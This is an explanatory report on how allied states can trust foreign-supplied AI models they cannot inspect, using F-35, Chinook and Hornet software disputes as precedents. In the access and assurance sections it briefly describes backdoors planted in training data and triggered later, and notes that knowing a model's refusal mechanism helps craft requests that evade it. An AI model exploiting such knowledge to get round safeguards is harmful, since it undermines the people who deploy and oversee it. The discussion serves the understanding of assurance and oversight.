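# How allies can trust AI systems they cannot fully inspect or modify

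## What can an ally not see or change in a shared AI system?

Allied armed forces have long bought aircraft, missiles and software from one another, and they now buy artificial intelligence (AI) as well. These AI models learn from very large amounts of data to read, summarise, write and advise. A shared model is one that a supplier in one allied country builds and another allied state (the "ally") uses. "Supplier" can mean the company that builds the model or the state with legal power over that company, and the two do not always want the same thing.

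In NATO, the supplier of a shared AI system is usually American. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, says the United States dominates both the AI industry and the military use of AI, and argues that European members need to be able to use AI in defence, including advanced models, without the United States. Until they can, they depend on models that they did not train and mostly cannot inspect.

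Suppose a mid-sized NATO state licenses an American model to sort intelligence reports. Its intelligence service receives several thousand documents each day: intercepted messages, notes on satellite images, summaries from partner services, and press articles from across the border. The model reads each document, gives it a priority, writes a two-line summary, and sends it to a desk. Analysts read the high-priority documents carefully and the low-priority ones hardly at all, so a report that the model ranks too low may go unnoticed.

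The state is imaginary, but purchases of this kind are under way. Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract with NATO's Communications and Information Agency for a cloud system that can run AI and has no connection to the internet. The alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre will use it for classified work.

### From training data to a working system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how companies build such models in stages. The company collects training data, such as text and images, from across the internet and filters out duplicates and some harmful content. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. These strengths, called weights, are the learned numbers that determine how the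 model behaves. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Next, the company fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. This turns a model that can continue any text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The company then builds a system around the model, with standing instructions, connections to documents and other software, and safety filters that block harmful requests or answers. After releasing the system to users, the company updates it, often through more fine-tuning, so the model may change within months while the product name stays the same.

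The effects of these layers look alike from outside. If the sorting model refuses to summarise a report about explosives, the cause may be the weights, the standing instructions or a filter. Each needs a different fix, and the ally may not control any of the three.

The developer normally keeps nearly everything in this chain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could show an outside examiner: the weights, saved versions from earlier in training, variants with fewer safeguards, records of computing use, test results with the prompts and scoring rules behind them, incident reports and the minutes of board meetings. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an organisation that deploys another company's model typically has the logs, the instructions it wrote, the document stores it connected and the configuration,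 but not the weights or the training data.

Models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. The mid-sized state cannot look up how much of that data is in its own language or its adversary's, so it can only infer this by testing the model.

### Why weights do not read like source code

Engineers build ordinary software from source code, a set of instructions that people can read. An older program for sorting reports might contain a rule that marks a report urgent if it mentions a missile launch. An engineer who finds that rule knows how the program will apply it to future reports, and can change the rule and rebuild the program. Large programs are hard to read, and serious flaws can go unnoticed for years, but a trained reader can work out what each line means.

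A file of weights holds billions of numbers, with no line containing a rule to treat missile launches as urgent. Whatever leads the model to do so is spread across many of those numbers, which also serve other purposes. Nobody wrote the rule down, because training produced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

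Weights can be partly understood, though. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, have worked out some small mechanisms in detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Some components detect that one name has appeared twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. That explains one behaviour, but it is a long way from explaining how a much larger model ranks an ambiguous report about troop movements.

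Barez and colleagues give reasons to expect slow progress in understanding how AI models work. Building one type of analysis tool for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and leading models are far larger. Even small networks are hard to explain fully. Three research teams in turn explained how networks trained on a narrow mathematical task worked, and each later team found the earlier explanation incomplete. Incomplete coverage is a worse problem for an ally, because an examiner who has studied part of a model and found no mechanism for deception can report only that none turned up in that part.

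Most of these methods run the model and watch its internal activity, rather than reading its weights as an engineer reads code. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) treats it as a research question whether another AI model could work from the written-out weights alone, without running the network. An examiner who must run the model learns about the inputs tried, but not necessarily about any others.

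The difference also makes tampering harder to detect. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that tampering with training data becomes part of what the model has learned and may leave no obvious trace in the finished system. Repair is harder too. Researchers can now edit single facts inside a model with less damage to its other abilities than early methods caused, but an engineer still has to test the edited model to find out what else has changed.

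### Four levels of access

People who test AI models commonly distinguish black-box access, which lets them only send a model inputs and read its outputs, from white-box access, which lets them examine its weights and internal activity. For a state, access has four levels, because it also matters whose computers the model runs on and whether the model comes with any record of its history.

With a hosted service, the model runs in the supplier's data centre. The mid-sized state sends its reports there and gets rankings back. It can keep its own record of both, rewrite its instructions and compare the results, and the supplier may offer limited fine-tuning. The supplier decides which version runs, what the filters block and whether the service continues. Testing is limited too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that safeguards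 around the model can hide its capabilities and that usage caps can leave a tester with too few results. The secret reports also sit on a foreign company's machines. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this case, military data analysis in a foreign company's AI cloud, to illustrate fears of intelligence leakage and remote interference.

A sealed copy of the model runs in the ally's own building, but its weights stay locked. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the two forms Google sells, connected and air-gapped (fully disconnected). In the connected form, the customer's hardware runs Google's Gemini model inside confidential virtual machines, protected compartments that shield the weights and the customer's prompts while the model is working. The hardware needs a constant connection to Google. According to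 Google Cloud's documentation, if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

Running the model on a disconnected machine removes that dependence, but the weights stay locked. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes one such machine, largely from an interview with the head of the company that resells it. The customer cannot extract or inspect the weights, tampering disables the machine, and a new version arrives over a brief private connection or on a replacement server. An ally with this machine controls the room, the network and the logs, and nobody can change the model overnight from abroad. But the ally still has only black-box access to the model, even though the weights are on its premises.

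An ally with a full copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, watch its internal activity, replace the filters, and keep running a version it likes for as long as it has suitable chips. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can do the same. But the ally cannot tell from the weights alone what data the model was trained on, or who could have added something to that data.

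The fourth level of access adds the training records to the weights, which lets an ally see how the model was made. The records include the training data or a detailed account of it, versions of the model saved during training, the fine-tuning examples and the logs. An ally could search the data for planted material and compare saved versions to find when a behaviour first appeared. Both *AI Forensics* and Brundage et al. count training data as part of white-box access, but an ally does better to treat the data and the weights separately, because a supplier can hand over the weights and nothing else. Usually, only the company itself has this fourth level of access. Even with it, an ally would have trillions of examples to search, and retraining the model to check the records would cost about as much as the original training.

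### Five assurances that can come apart

A minister who asks whether the sorting model is trustworthy is asking about five things at once. Information security has standard terms for three of them, and Banerjee and Aarne apply those terms to AI.

- Availability: the model works when the state needs it, including on the first night of a crisis.
- Confidentiality: the reports, and the analysts' questions about them, stay with the people entitled to see them.
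- Integrity: nobody has secretly altered the model, its training data or the machinery around it, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
- Alignment: the model pursues what its legitimate users and overseers intend, within the limits they set.
- Freedom to modify: the state can change the model for its own purposes without asking.

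If a state keeps a sealed, disconnected copy of the system in its own bunker, no one abroad can read the reports or switch the machine off remotely, so confidentiality is strong and availability fairly good. But if somebody planted a backdoor during training, the copy includes it, and integrity has failed.

Even a copy that no one has tampered with may give a low rank to a report about fishing boats loitering over a seabed cable, because little in its training indicated that such boats were important. This is a failure of alignment, since the model is not doing what this state's analysts want. If better instructions do not fix it, the state cannot retrain the model without the full weights. If it had them, it would also have to guard them, because every official able to improve the model could also corrupt it.

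A measure that secures one assurance can weaken another. The connected sealed copy maintains a link to Google so that the company can check the integrity of the protected software. But this link also makes availability depend on an internet connection and Google's continued cooperation.

Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, reports that American companies told their government of six recurring concerns, probably reflecting what foreign customers had told them: control over data, computing, models and deployment options, exposure to US legal demands, and the risk that Washington disrupts or withdraws access. Chavez judges that the current American offer mainly addresses control at the point of use and may leave the last two concerns unmet. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data in its possession, custody or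 control, wherever it stores that data. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds limits what the provider can disclose, and a disconnected copy of the system should leave it little to disclose.

### Why suppliers hold back

The supplier has reasons for withholding access, and several of them are good. The first is the risk of theft. Model weights are a file, and a thief who copies it gets the product of the whole training run. Suppliers take this risk seriously even with their own government. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs OpenAI's o3 model on a supercomputer on a classified network, and according to a press account excerpted by van der Weij, the weights arrived there in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort. Every ally that receives a full copy adds another building and another set of administrators through which the weights could leak, and nobody can recall a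 leaked copy.

Misuse is a separate worry because it can happen even if nobody steals the weights. Whoever holds them can remove safeguards more easily and use the model where the company cannot monitor it. An ally may have lawful reasons to do this, such as analysing reports about explosives, but the company cannot be sure who will hold the weights in five years. Details of the safeguards are also sensitive. Barez and colleagues point out that someone who knows which internal mechanism produces refusals can design requests that avoid triggering it.

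AI companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Training methods, data choices and the results of failed experiments are much of what separates one company from its rivals, and an ally's defence ministry may employ contractors who also work for those rivals. Where American export law requires a licence, even a company willing to share needs its government's permission, and Chavez notes that Washington has not guaranteed partners access that would hold regardless of licensing and policy discretion. That discretion worries allies, but it is useful to the United States, which may want to stop a sensitive technology from spreading or to keep some leverage.

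These reasons are stronger against some requests than others. The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending full weights to a dozen governments, but it gives little reason to stop an ally's engineers from reading test records at the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but observe that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. They suggest that a few members of an examining team read the most sensitive records on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

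## What happened when allies asked for the source code of American aircraft?

Allies argued with American suppliers over software long before anyone sold AI models. Three of the disputes concern aircraft: Australia's F/A-18 Hornet fighters in the 1980s, eight Chinook helicopters that Britain ordered in 1995, and the F-35 fighter, which Britain helped pay for. Australia and Britain are among America's closest allies, and they mostly wanted source code, which engineers can read. A mid-sized NATO state that wants to look inside an AI model is in a weaker position, because its ties to Washington are not as close and a model is harder to read than source code.

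### Australia's Hornets

Kim Beazley was Australia's defence minister from 1984 to 1990. In his farewell speech to parliament on 20 September 2007, he said he learned early in the job that the radar of the Hornet, Australia's front-line fighter, could not identify most aircraft in the region as hostile. *Beazley's Last (Parliamentary) Speech*, by the blogger Stilgherrian, reproduces the text. A radar can detect an aircraft without identifying it, and a pilot who cannot tell an enemy fighter from an airliner cannot safely fire at long range. Beazley believed the Hornets could not shoot down the enemies they were most likely to meet.

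Beazley asked Washington for what he called the radar's codes, a vague term. *Australia 'cracked top-secret US jet fighter codes'* (Woolford, 2007) reports his explanation that the existing codes related to aircraft of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Europe, and not to those in Australia's region. The codes therefore sound like a stored library of aircraft types, or the means of changing one, which is much less than the source code of the whole radar.

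Beazley said he fought over the codes for five years with Caspar Weinberger, Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, all senior Pentagon officials then. The Americans kept saying they would provide the codes but never did. He did not say why, but one possible reason is that such a library reveals which aircraft the United States can recognise and, by omission, which it cannot.

Beazley told parliament, "In the end, we spied on them and we extracted the codes ourselves." He said he was discussing this in public only because Australia had since got another radar that could identify the region's aircraft.

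Nearly all of this account depends on Beazley's word. Dawn's *Australia spied on US, says ex-minister* (2007) and Woolford's article both report what he said, and neither quotes an American official or a document. His versions also differ. In the speech, he said Australia spied and extracted the codes. In further remarks that Woolford reports, he said Australia "tried to crack the codes" and "made a lot of progress", while the Americans knew about it and were intrigued. If the later version is right, the work was closer to taking apart a machine Australia already owned than to espionage. Beazley was in a position to know, and he said the story was familiar inside the defence department, so there is little reason to doubt that the gap existed or that Australian engineers tried to close it themselves. How far they got is much less certain, and a different radar finally met the need.

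### Britain's Chinooks

In July 1995 Britain's Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying from Boeing should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation, for use by special forces. These eight, known as the Mk3, were to cost £259 million, and the ministry expected the first six by November 1998, according to *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

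The trouble started because the cockpit was too small for the displays for the weather radar and other new systems. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford that, so it settled on a hybrid, found on no other Chinook, that kept part of the old analogue cockpit and added digital systems and displays.

Software now drove instruments that pilots would depend on in cloud or darkness. Before such an aircraft enters service, the ministry needs a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft is safe to fly. Test flights are weak evidence about software because a fault may appear only under a rare combination of inputs. British defence standards therefore called for engineers to analyse the code and its documentation.

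The contract did not provide for that analysis, which officials had assumed they could do without. The new displays derived from the Dutch ones, so officials planned to argue that the British cockpit was safe because it was similar to one already in service. But the hybrid was too different for that argument to work, and when this became clear, the ministry had no contractual right to the evidence it needed instead.

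Boeing delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met the contract and in some respects exceeded it. The ministry could not accept them into service because nobody could show that the software was sound, even though nobody had shown it to be faulty. Pilots could fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could navigate by sight without relying on the flight displays. These restrictions ruled out everything except limited trials.

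According to Army Technology, Boeing refused to hand over the code when the ministry did ask, citing its intellectual property. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had indicated it would allow access to some software data, but the auditors doubted that this would be enough. The analysis would be slow and expensive, and it might not succeed, because the older software had not been written to suit the techniques engineers use to confirm a robust design.

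The ministry spent the next few years on a project called Fix to Field, which was meant to make the helicopters usable as ordered. In March 2007, with British forces in Afghanistan short of helicopters, the ministry abandoned that project and chose "Reversion", which would convert them to roughly the standard of its ordinary Mk2 Chinooks. The first converted helicopter flew successfully in July 2009, according to *Military equipment (post-conflict)*, a section of the official inquiry into the Iraq war. The total cost was about £422 million, or £52.5 million per helicopter.

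The delay also put soldiers in more danger. UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), which summarises the Public Accounts Committee's findings, describes how troops in Afghanistan travelled more often on dangerous roads because they had too few helicopters. Special forces had to use Mk2 Chinooks with bolt-on night equipment that made the helicopters harder to fly.

Edward Leigh, the committee's chairman, said the programme had been "hamstrung from the start" by the failure to secure the source code. That is a fair account of why the helicopters went into storage, but not of why they stayed there so long. The auditors named several other causes.

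- The ministry had listed 100 essential features for the helicopter, and the contract delivered 55. For most of the others the ministry could find no record of why its officials had not contracted for them, though lack of money seems to have played a large part.
- Decisions were slow. The National Audit Office concluded in 2008 that the ministry would not have needed Reversion if it had moved faster on Fix to Field.
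- The final decision was hasty. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reports the auditors' view that Fix to Field, though £85 million dearer, was "well planned, technically mature, and affordable". The ministry dropped it without consulting Boeing about the cost of the alternative, and the estimate for that alternative then rose by 70 per cent.

A company withheld the code under a contract that British officials had signed, and the American government played little part. The officials needed evidence for a safety case, and a clause in 1995 requiring analysis to British standards might have secured it without Britain owning the code. By 2007 the ministry was willing to give up the special equipment and return to a configuration it already knew. The dependence continues. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 about a certification risk on Britain's next Chinooks, the defence minister Luke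 Pollard replied that the risk concerned the timely sharing of information (Parallel Parliament, *Chinook Helicopters*, 2025).

### The F-35: a threat, a promise and a refusal

Britain asked early for the source code of the F-35, also called the Joint Strike Fighter. It had committed $2 billion to developing the aircraft, more than any other foreign partner, and was considering buying up to 138. The F-35 carried about eight million lines of code, which an American aerospace consultant said controlled everything from weapons and radar to the way the aircraft flies.

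On 14 March 2006 Lord Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, told the US Congress that Britain would not sign up to the next phase of the F-35 programme without the information and technology it needed for "operational sovereignty". FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reports that he meant Britain should be able to fit new equipment to the aircraft, improve it, fly it and maintain it as it chose, "without recourse to others". Rear Admiral Raydon Gates, head of Australia's defence staff in Washington, made a similar demand. Tom Burbage of Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, called the issue more emotional than factual. He said that Britain would not receive aircraft until 2014 and that the United States did not release technology so far in advance.

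President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair took up the dispute themselves. On 26 May they announced that Britain would have "the ability to successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft, and so would keep operational sovereignty over it. Their statement, as reported in Space Daily's *Bush, Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), promised this ability but did not mention source code. American officials said the British would be able to adapt the aircraft themselves without calling in American technicians.

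In July senior procurement officials from both countries signed a statement of principles, with classified annexes on particular technologies to follow, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. When Drayson signed the agreement for the next phase on 12 December, he said he had received "the necessary assurances", FlightGlobal reported.

In November 2009, Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Jim Wolf of Reuters that no partner would get the source code. "That includes everybody," he said. The United States would instead set up a facility, probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to integrate software changes and send new versions to every country flying the aircraft. Schreiber said this gave all the partners a way to upgrade. He said nobody was completely happy, but everybody was "satisfied" and understood.

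Whether the United States broke a promise depends on what it had agreed to. Moore, Young and colleagues (2010), in *U.S. Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, a presentation from Britain's Cranfield University, state that Britain "got access" to the code in 2006 and that the United States reopened the issue in 2009. The Bush-Blair statement is too weak to support that claim, because it is also compatible with an arrangement in which American engineers make the changes Britain asks for. The classified annexes may contain more, but outsiders cannot check them. The British ministry did not complain of a breach. It told Reuters, in *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*, that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to keep receiving it under the 2006 agreements.

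### Why Washington kept the code

One American worry was that the code would spread beyond Britain. An observer close to the programme told the website DoDBuzz that sharing it would turn the British aircraft into a "Trojan Horse". *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) explains that the concern was about citizens of other European Union countries who worked for British firms and whom Washington could not vet. An exception for Britain would also have been awkward to explain to the seven other partners, or to Israel, which had asked for the code as part of a possible purchase.

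Lockheed Martin gave an engineering reason. The F-35's software is highly integrated, so a change to one function can affect others, and the company said the partners had agreed to upgrade as a community, which kept the aircraft affordable. The argument has some merit, because if nine countries each altered the code, the programme would have nine versions to maintain, and an upgrade that worked on one might fail on another. The arrangement also suited Lockheed commercially. Defense Industry Daily pointed out that nobody had published the terms on which allies could use the American facility, or said whether Lockheed could stall upgrades that would help a competitor's products.

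The American government also sometimes lacked material it might otherwise have shared. Host (2019) reports that a dispute with Lockheed over the rights to nine algorithms was holding up the Pentagon's own simulation of the F-35. Allies can rely less on a supplier state's promise if a company owns part of what the state has promised.

Britain's bargaining power had been greatest before it signed. It had threatened to leave the programme in 2006 but did not leave in 2009, by which time it had put a great deal of money and political capital into the aircraft. It also wanted the US Senate to approve a defence trade treaty, and a congressional source told DoDBuzz that walking away over the source code would appear to jeopardise the special relationship.

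### The view from British industry and government

*Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (Moore, Ito and colleagues, 2011) reports what 16 British people who dealt with the F-35 programme thought of the American rules. Nine came from industry and seven from government, and all but one spoke anonymously. The companies could review the report for sensitive material. The group was small and was chosen because the rules affected its members' work, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problem that arose than of how common they were.

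Most of them accepted that the United States had to protect sensitive technology. They criticized the licensing process most harshly. Their views on source code differed, largely depending on what each person needed it for.

James Arbuthnot, chairman of the House of Commons Defence Committee and the only named interviewee, wanted Britain to be able to upgrade the F-35 without American approval. Otherwise, he said, Britain would be at the mercy of the United States. His main example was Meteor, a European air-to-air missile that Britain planned to fit to the aircraft. The missile had to be connected to the radar, the displays and the software that controls its release, and Arbuthnot thought that its maker, MBDA, could not do this properly without the F-35's source code. A government interviewee expected the United States to withhold the code and ask for Meteor's software instead, so that Americans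 could do the work. Britain would then have had to reveal MBDA's secrets to the United States to use the missile on British F-35s.

Other firms had managed with less access to source code. One industry representative said that his firm had eventually received the code it needed for its part of the work, but not all the code it wanted. A second firm had assumed from the start that it would get none, and either devised complicated workarounds or left the job to American companies. A third complained that its engineers had never been given access to the software, and that British firms would not fully understand what the aircraft's systems were doing when something failed.

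Britain built the Eurofighter Typhoon with European partners, and access to the code let the British government add new equipment quickly and on its own. An industry interviewee doubted that the government could do the same on the F-35, even with the relevant code. The work might require a British facility on American soil, which would be expensive and would have room for government staff but not British companies.

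Government interviewees tended to distinguish between using the aircraft and changing it. One thought it might be acceptable for upgrades to be done in the United States, and saw no reason to expect American interference in operations. Another was less sure, even though some of the assurances were in writing. This interviewee reported a view that Britain needed an exit strategy in case the assurances failed. Arbuthnot said the 2009 announcement was not a major concern at the time but could become one as Britain came closer to buying the aircraft.

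### Certifying, adapting and acting alone

The allies had at least three uses for source code, which call for different amounts of access, but much of this argument treated it as something an ally either has or lacks.

An ally needs evidence to certify an aircraft, but it does not need to own the source code or keep a copy. The supplier can analyse the software to the ally's standards, or the ally's engineers can read the code at the supplier's premises, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for the most sensitive records of AI companies. The right to do this has to be in the contract before the ally pays, and the software has to be of a kind that can be usefully analysed. At present, AI models largely are not. An ally could have the right to examine a model's weights but no accepted method for turning them into a safety case, which is the position British auditors feared the ministry would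 end up in.

Adapting a system takes more access, but often to only one part of it. Australia wanted its radar to recognise different aircraft, which probably required new entries in a library or a tool for writing them. Britain wanted to attach a missile. A supplier can meet such needs by opening that part of the system or by doing the work itself. If the supplier does the work, the ally has to wait its turn, pay the price asked and disclose what it wants changed. Beazley argued for five years, which suggests how long the wait can be when the supplier's own forces do not share the problem.

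Independence in Drayson's sense, "without recourse to others", was the only aim that required the full source code, and even the code would not have been enough. Britain would also have needed engineers who understood it, facilities for testing changes, and the money to maintain its own version as the American one changed. It accepted a narrower kind of sovereignty, the freedom to use the aircraft when and where it chose. That left it dependent on the United States for new software for as long as it flew the F-35, an issue that came up again in the 2025 public argument over an American "kill switch".

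## Who controls software updates and data after a weapon is delivered?

In early March 2025, President Donald Trump cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers in several European countries then asked whether Washington could also use a hidden "kill switch" to disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". Switzerland had ordered the aircraft, and its defence department said in a statement reproduced in Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently* that nobody could block the F-35 by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that manages the aircraft for all its users, later said, "There is no kill switch."

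Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* included that statement and a reply from Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She agreed that the United States could not take control of an F-35 remotely, but said that if it stopped providing maintenance support and spare parts, and cut the jets off from American computer networks, they "would quickly be hobbled". TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* makes the same argument at length and also reports no evidence of a dedicated switch.

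Both sides can be right, because the denials concerned a remote command and Pettyjohn was talking about supplies. The Swiss statement acknowledged that complete independence would require developing the weapons entirely in Switzerland, which it described as unrealistic. In 2019 the United States, with support from other partners, removed Turkey from the programme because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for. But Turkey never took its jets home, so its case does not show how long a working fleet would last without support, which depends on the kind of support that stops.

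### Mission data files

A mission data file is a loadable library of threats and targets that the F-35 uses to identify what its sensors detect. According to DVIDS's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, it gives pilots warning of the radars and surface-to-air missiles they may meet, and information on how to counter them. Aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, adds that the file contains models of enemy radars, which the aircraft uses to plot the route where those radars are least likely to detect it.

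An ally that stopped receiving new files could still fly with the last one, but that file would become less useful as the enemy moved its radars, changed their signals or added new ones. Pettyjohn expects F-35s without updates to be "much more likely to be shot down", but neither she nor TWZ estimates how many days or months this would take. The file would presumably go out of date slowly in peacetime and much faster in a war, when both sides change their equipment and tactics to surprise each other.

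Britain originally wanted its own laboratory for writing mission data files. According to Sweetman, it asked again in 2006 and received a definite refusal in 2009, when Washington also refused to release the source code. In 2016 Robert Kraus, who directed the American unit that supports the partners, told Air Force Reserve Command that the partners had "no indigenous capability to create mission data". The compromise was to let partners write their own files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

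Australia and Britain split the cost of one F-35 software laboratory equally. It began producing files in temporary rooms in June 2018 and moved into its own building in February 2020, according to AIN's *UK-Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). Canada, an original member, dropped out while it reconsidered which fighter to buy, but Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024) describes all three countries as running the laboratory jointly. Norway and Italy share a second laboratory, which began work in June 2019, according to Aviation Today (2023). It was formally accepted in September 2021, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Norway Italy Reprogramming Lab Formally Accepted* (2021).

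The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, an American air force page, sets out the terms of the compromise. The nations that use the laboratories pay for all the work. American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and security rules reserve certain functions for American citizens. The page lists 40 British and 20 Australian military personnel working with 30 Americans in the first laboratory, and 8 Italians and 7 Norwegians working with 35 Americans in the second. For the third laboratory, which serves every other foreign user, it lists 40 Americans and no foreign personnel.

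A partner with its own laboratory can therefore decide what its pilots' files contain and change them without waiting for American forces to share its priorities. Australia could not get that control for its Hornets in the 1980s. Countries such as Belgium and Denmark have less control because they depend on American staff to prepare their files. But even Britain does the work on an American base, with American colleagues whose part it cannot take over, and it could lose access if relations broke down. The mid-sized state with an AI model would be in a similar position if it fine-tuned the model in an American building with American engineers in the room.

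The laboratories also have practical limits. In 2020 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that even the American laboratory lacked the equipment to test mission data fully under realistic conditions. *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab* (Jennings) reports that a $106.94 million contract should bring the Australian, British and Canadian laboratory to full capability by December 2029, more than 11 years after it produced its first files.

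### The logistics network

Mission data reaches the aircraft through the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), a computer network that Lockheed built. Squadrons also use it to plan missions, track each jet's condition, order parts and guide mechanics through repairs. According to Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35* (2016), each squadron has a server that reports to a national server, which reports to a single global hub.

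A Lockheed vice president told Defense News that a squadron could work for about 30 days without connecting to its national server, storing its data until the link returned. The Pentagon gave the same figure for the whole fleet and said mechanics would record their work offline. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who ran the US Air Force's equipment command, compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. Her mechanics could fuel a jet and replace a part if they had a spare, but they eventually had to record the repair in ALIS so that the supply chain would send another spare.

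The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, warned in 2016 that ALIS had no backup and that the failure of one central server could take the entire fleet offline. The head of the F-35 programme said there was "absolutely" no truth in this. Three years later the Pentagon's chief tester was still urging trials of flying without ALIS for extended periods, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force Moving F-35's ALIS From A Big Broken Box* (2019), which suggests that nobody had tested the 30-day figure thoroughly. The US Air Force's *In Air Force first, 388th FW uses Red Flag* (2022) states that when ALIS is inaccessible or faulty, launching F-35s is "either difficult or impossible".

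The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different failures. A squadron that loses its outside link can still use its own server, but if it loses that server, it has to do the work by hand. An ally in a dispute with Washington would probably lose the link first, and would then have about a month before the gaps in its records and orders became serious. There is no evidence in these accounts that the jets shut themselves down on the 31st day. By contrast, the connected, sealed copy of Google's Gemini model stops working after 30 minutes without its link to the company.

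The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. The change began with moving the existing ALIS software onto new hardware, according to Lockheed's F-35 manager, quoted in Defense Daily's *F-35 Program and Lockheed Martin Starting Transition to Cloud-Based Logistics Program*. ODIN is meant partly to give the American government more access to the technical data. Diana Maurer of the GAO told Federal News Network that Lockheed "essentially owns the system" because the government gave the contractor almost all support of the aircraft from the start.

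### Spare parts and software releases

Many of the F-35's critical electronic components come in sealed boxes that export rules forbid the user to open. TWZ reports that a faulty box must go back to an approved facility, and that nobody in the user's own country knows how to repair it. All the countries in the programme draw on a shared pool of parts. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) notes a 2012 decision that these parts belong to the US government until they are installed on an aircraft, so an ally may be storing spares it does not own.

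The pool is short of parts even in normal times. In the American fleet, which has full access to it, the share of time that an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The share of time that it could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 per cent. Missing spares are one of several causes, along with slow repairs and corrosion. An ally without resupply could strip some jets to keep others flying, but TWZ expects that to work only "for a period of time". There is no published estimate of how long that would be, and it would depend on how many spares the ally had and how intensively it flew its jets.

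Lockheed also releases new versions of the aircraft's own software, which add weapons and improve sensors. Losing access to these would do the least immediate harm, since a working aircraft would keep its present abilities while other countries' jets improved. According to the Swiss statement, American air-to-air missiles likewise stay usable whether or not Switzerland accepts an upgrade. But a late release can cause problems immediately for a new aircraft. US Air Force officials told the GAO that performance fell in 2025 partly because the programme had accepted jets that could not fly missions until delayed software arrived.

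Some analysts think Europeans worry too much about the F-35 in particular. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, accepted that the dependence was real, but wrote that mission data and ALIS are not the main problem for a country that also relies on the United States for finding targets, long-range communications and munitions. In RUSI's *If there is a 'kill switch' in the F-35* (2025), he said that complete independence would take "a decade of vast investment" and that buying different jets would not achieve it. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, pointed out that the dependence is mutual, since BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023.

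Most buyers have stayed with the F-35. Canada and Portugal said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their options. Switzerland confirmed its purchase but expects to get 30 aircraft instead of 36, a cut that AFP's *Swiss eyeing fewer F-35 fighter jets due to US price hike* (2026) attributes to cost.

### What Israel obtained

Israel negotiated better terms than any other F-35 buyer. TWZ describes it as the only user that can operate its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software on them and do major maintenance itself. Defense.info's *A Tale of Two Air Forces* quotes an Israeli officer saying in 2016 that ALIS was efficient, but "built for countries that don't have missiles falling on them". Israel's initial order of 19 aircraft came with a $400 million agreement to develop and fit Israeli electronic warfare systems, which detect and jam enemy radars, according to the Washington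 Free Beacon. Israel also received its own test aircraft, which Janes' *Israel receives F-35I testbed to develop national capabilities* describes as the first based outside the United States.

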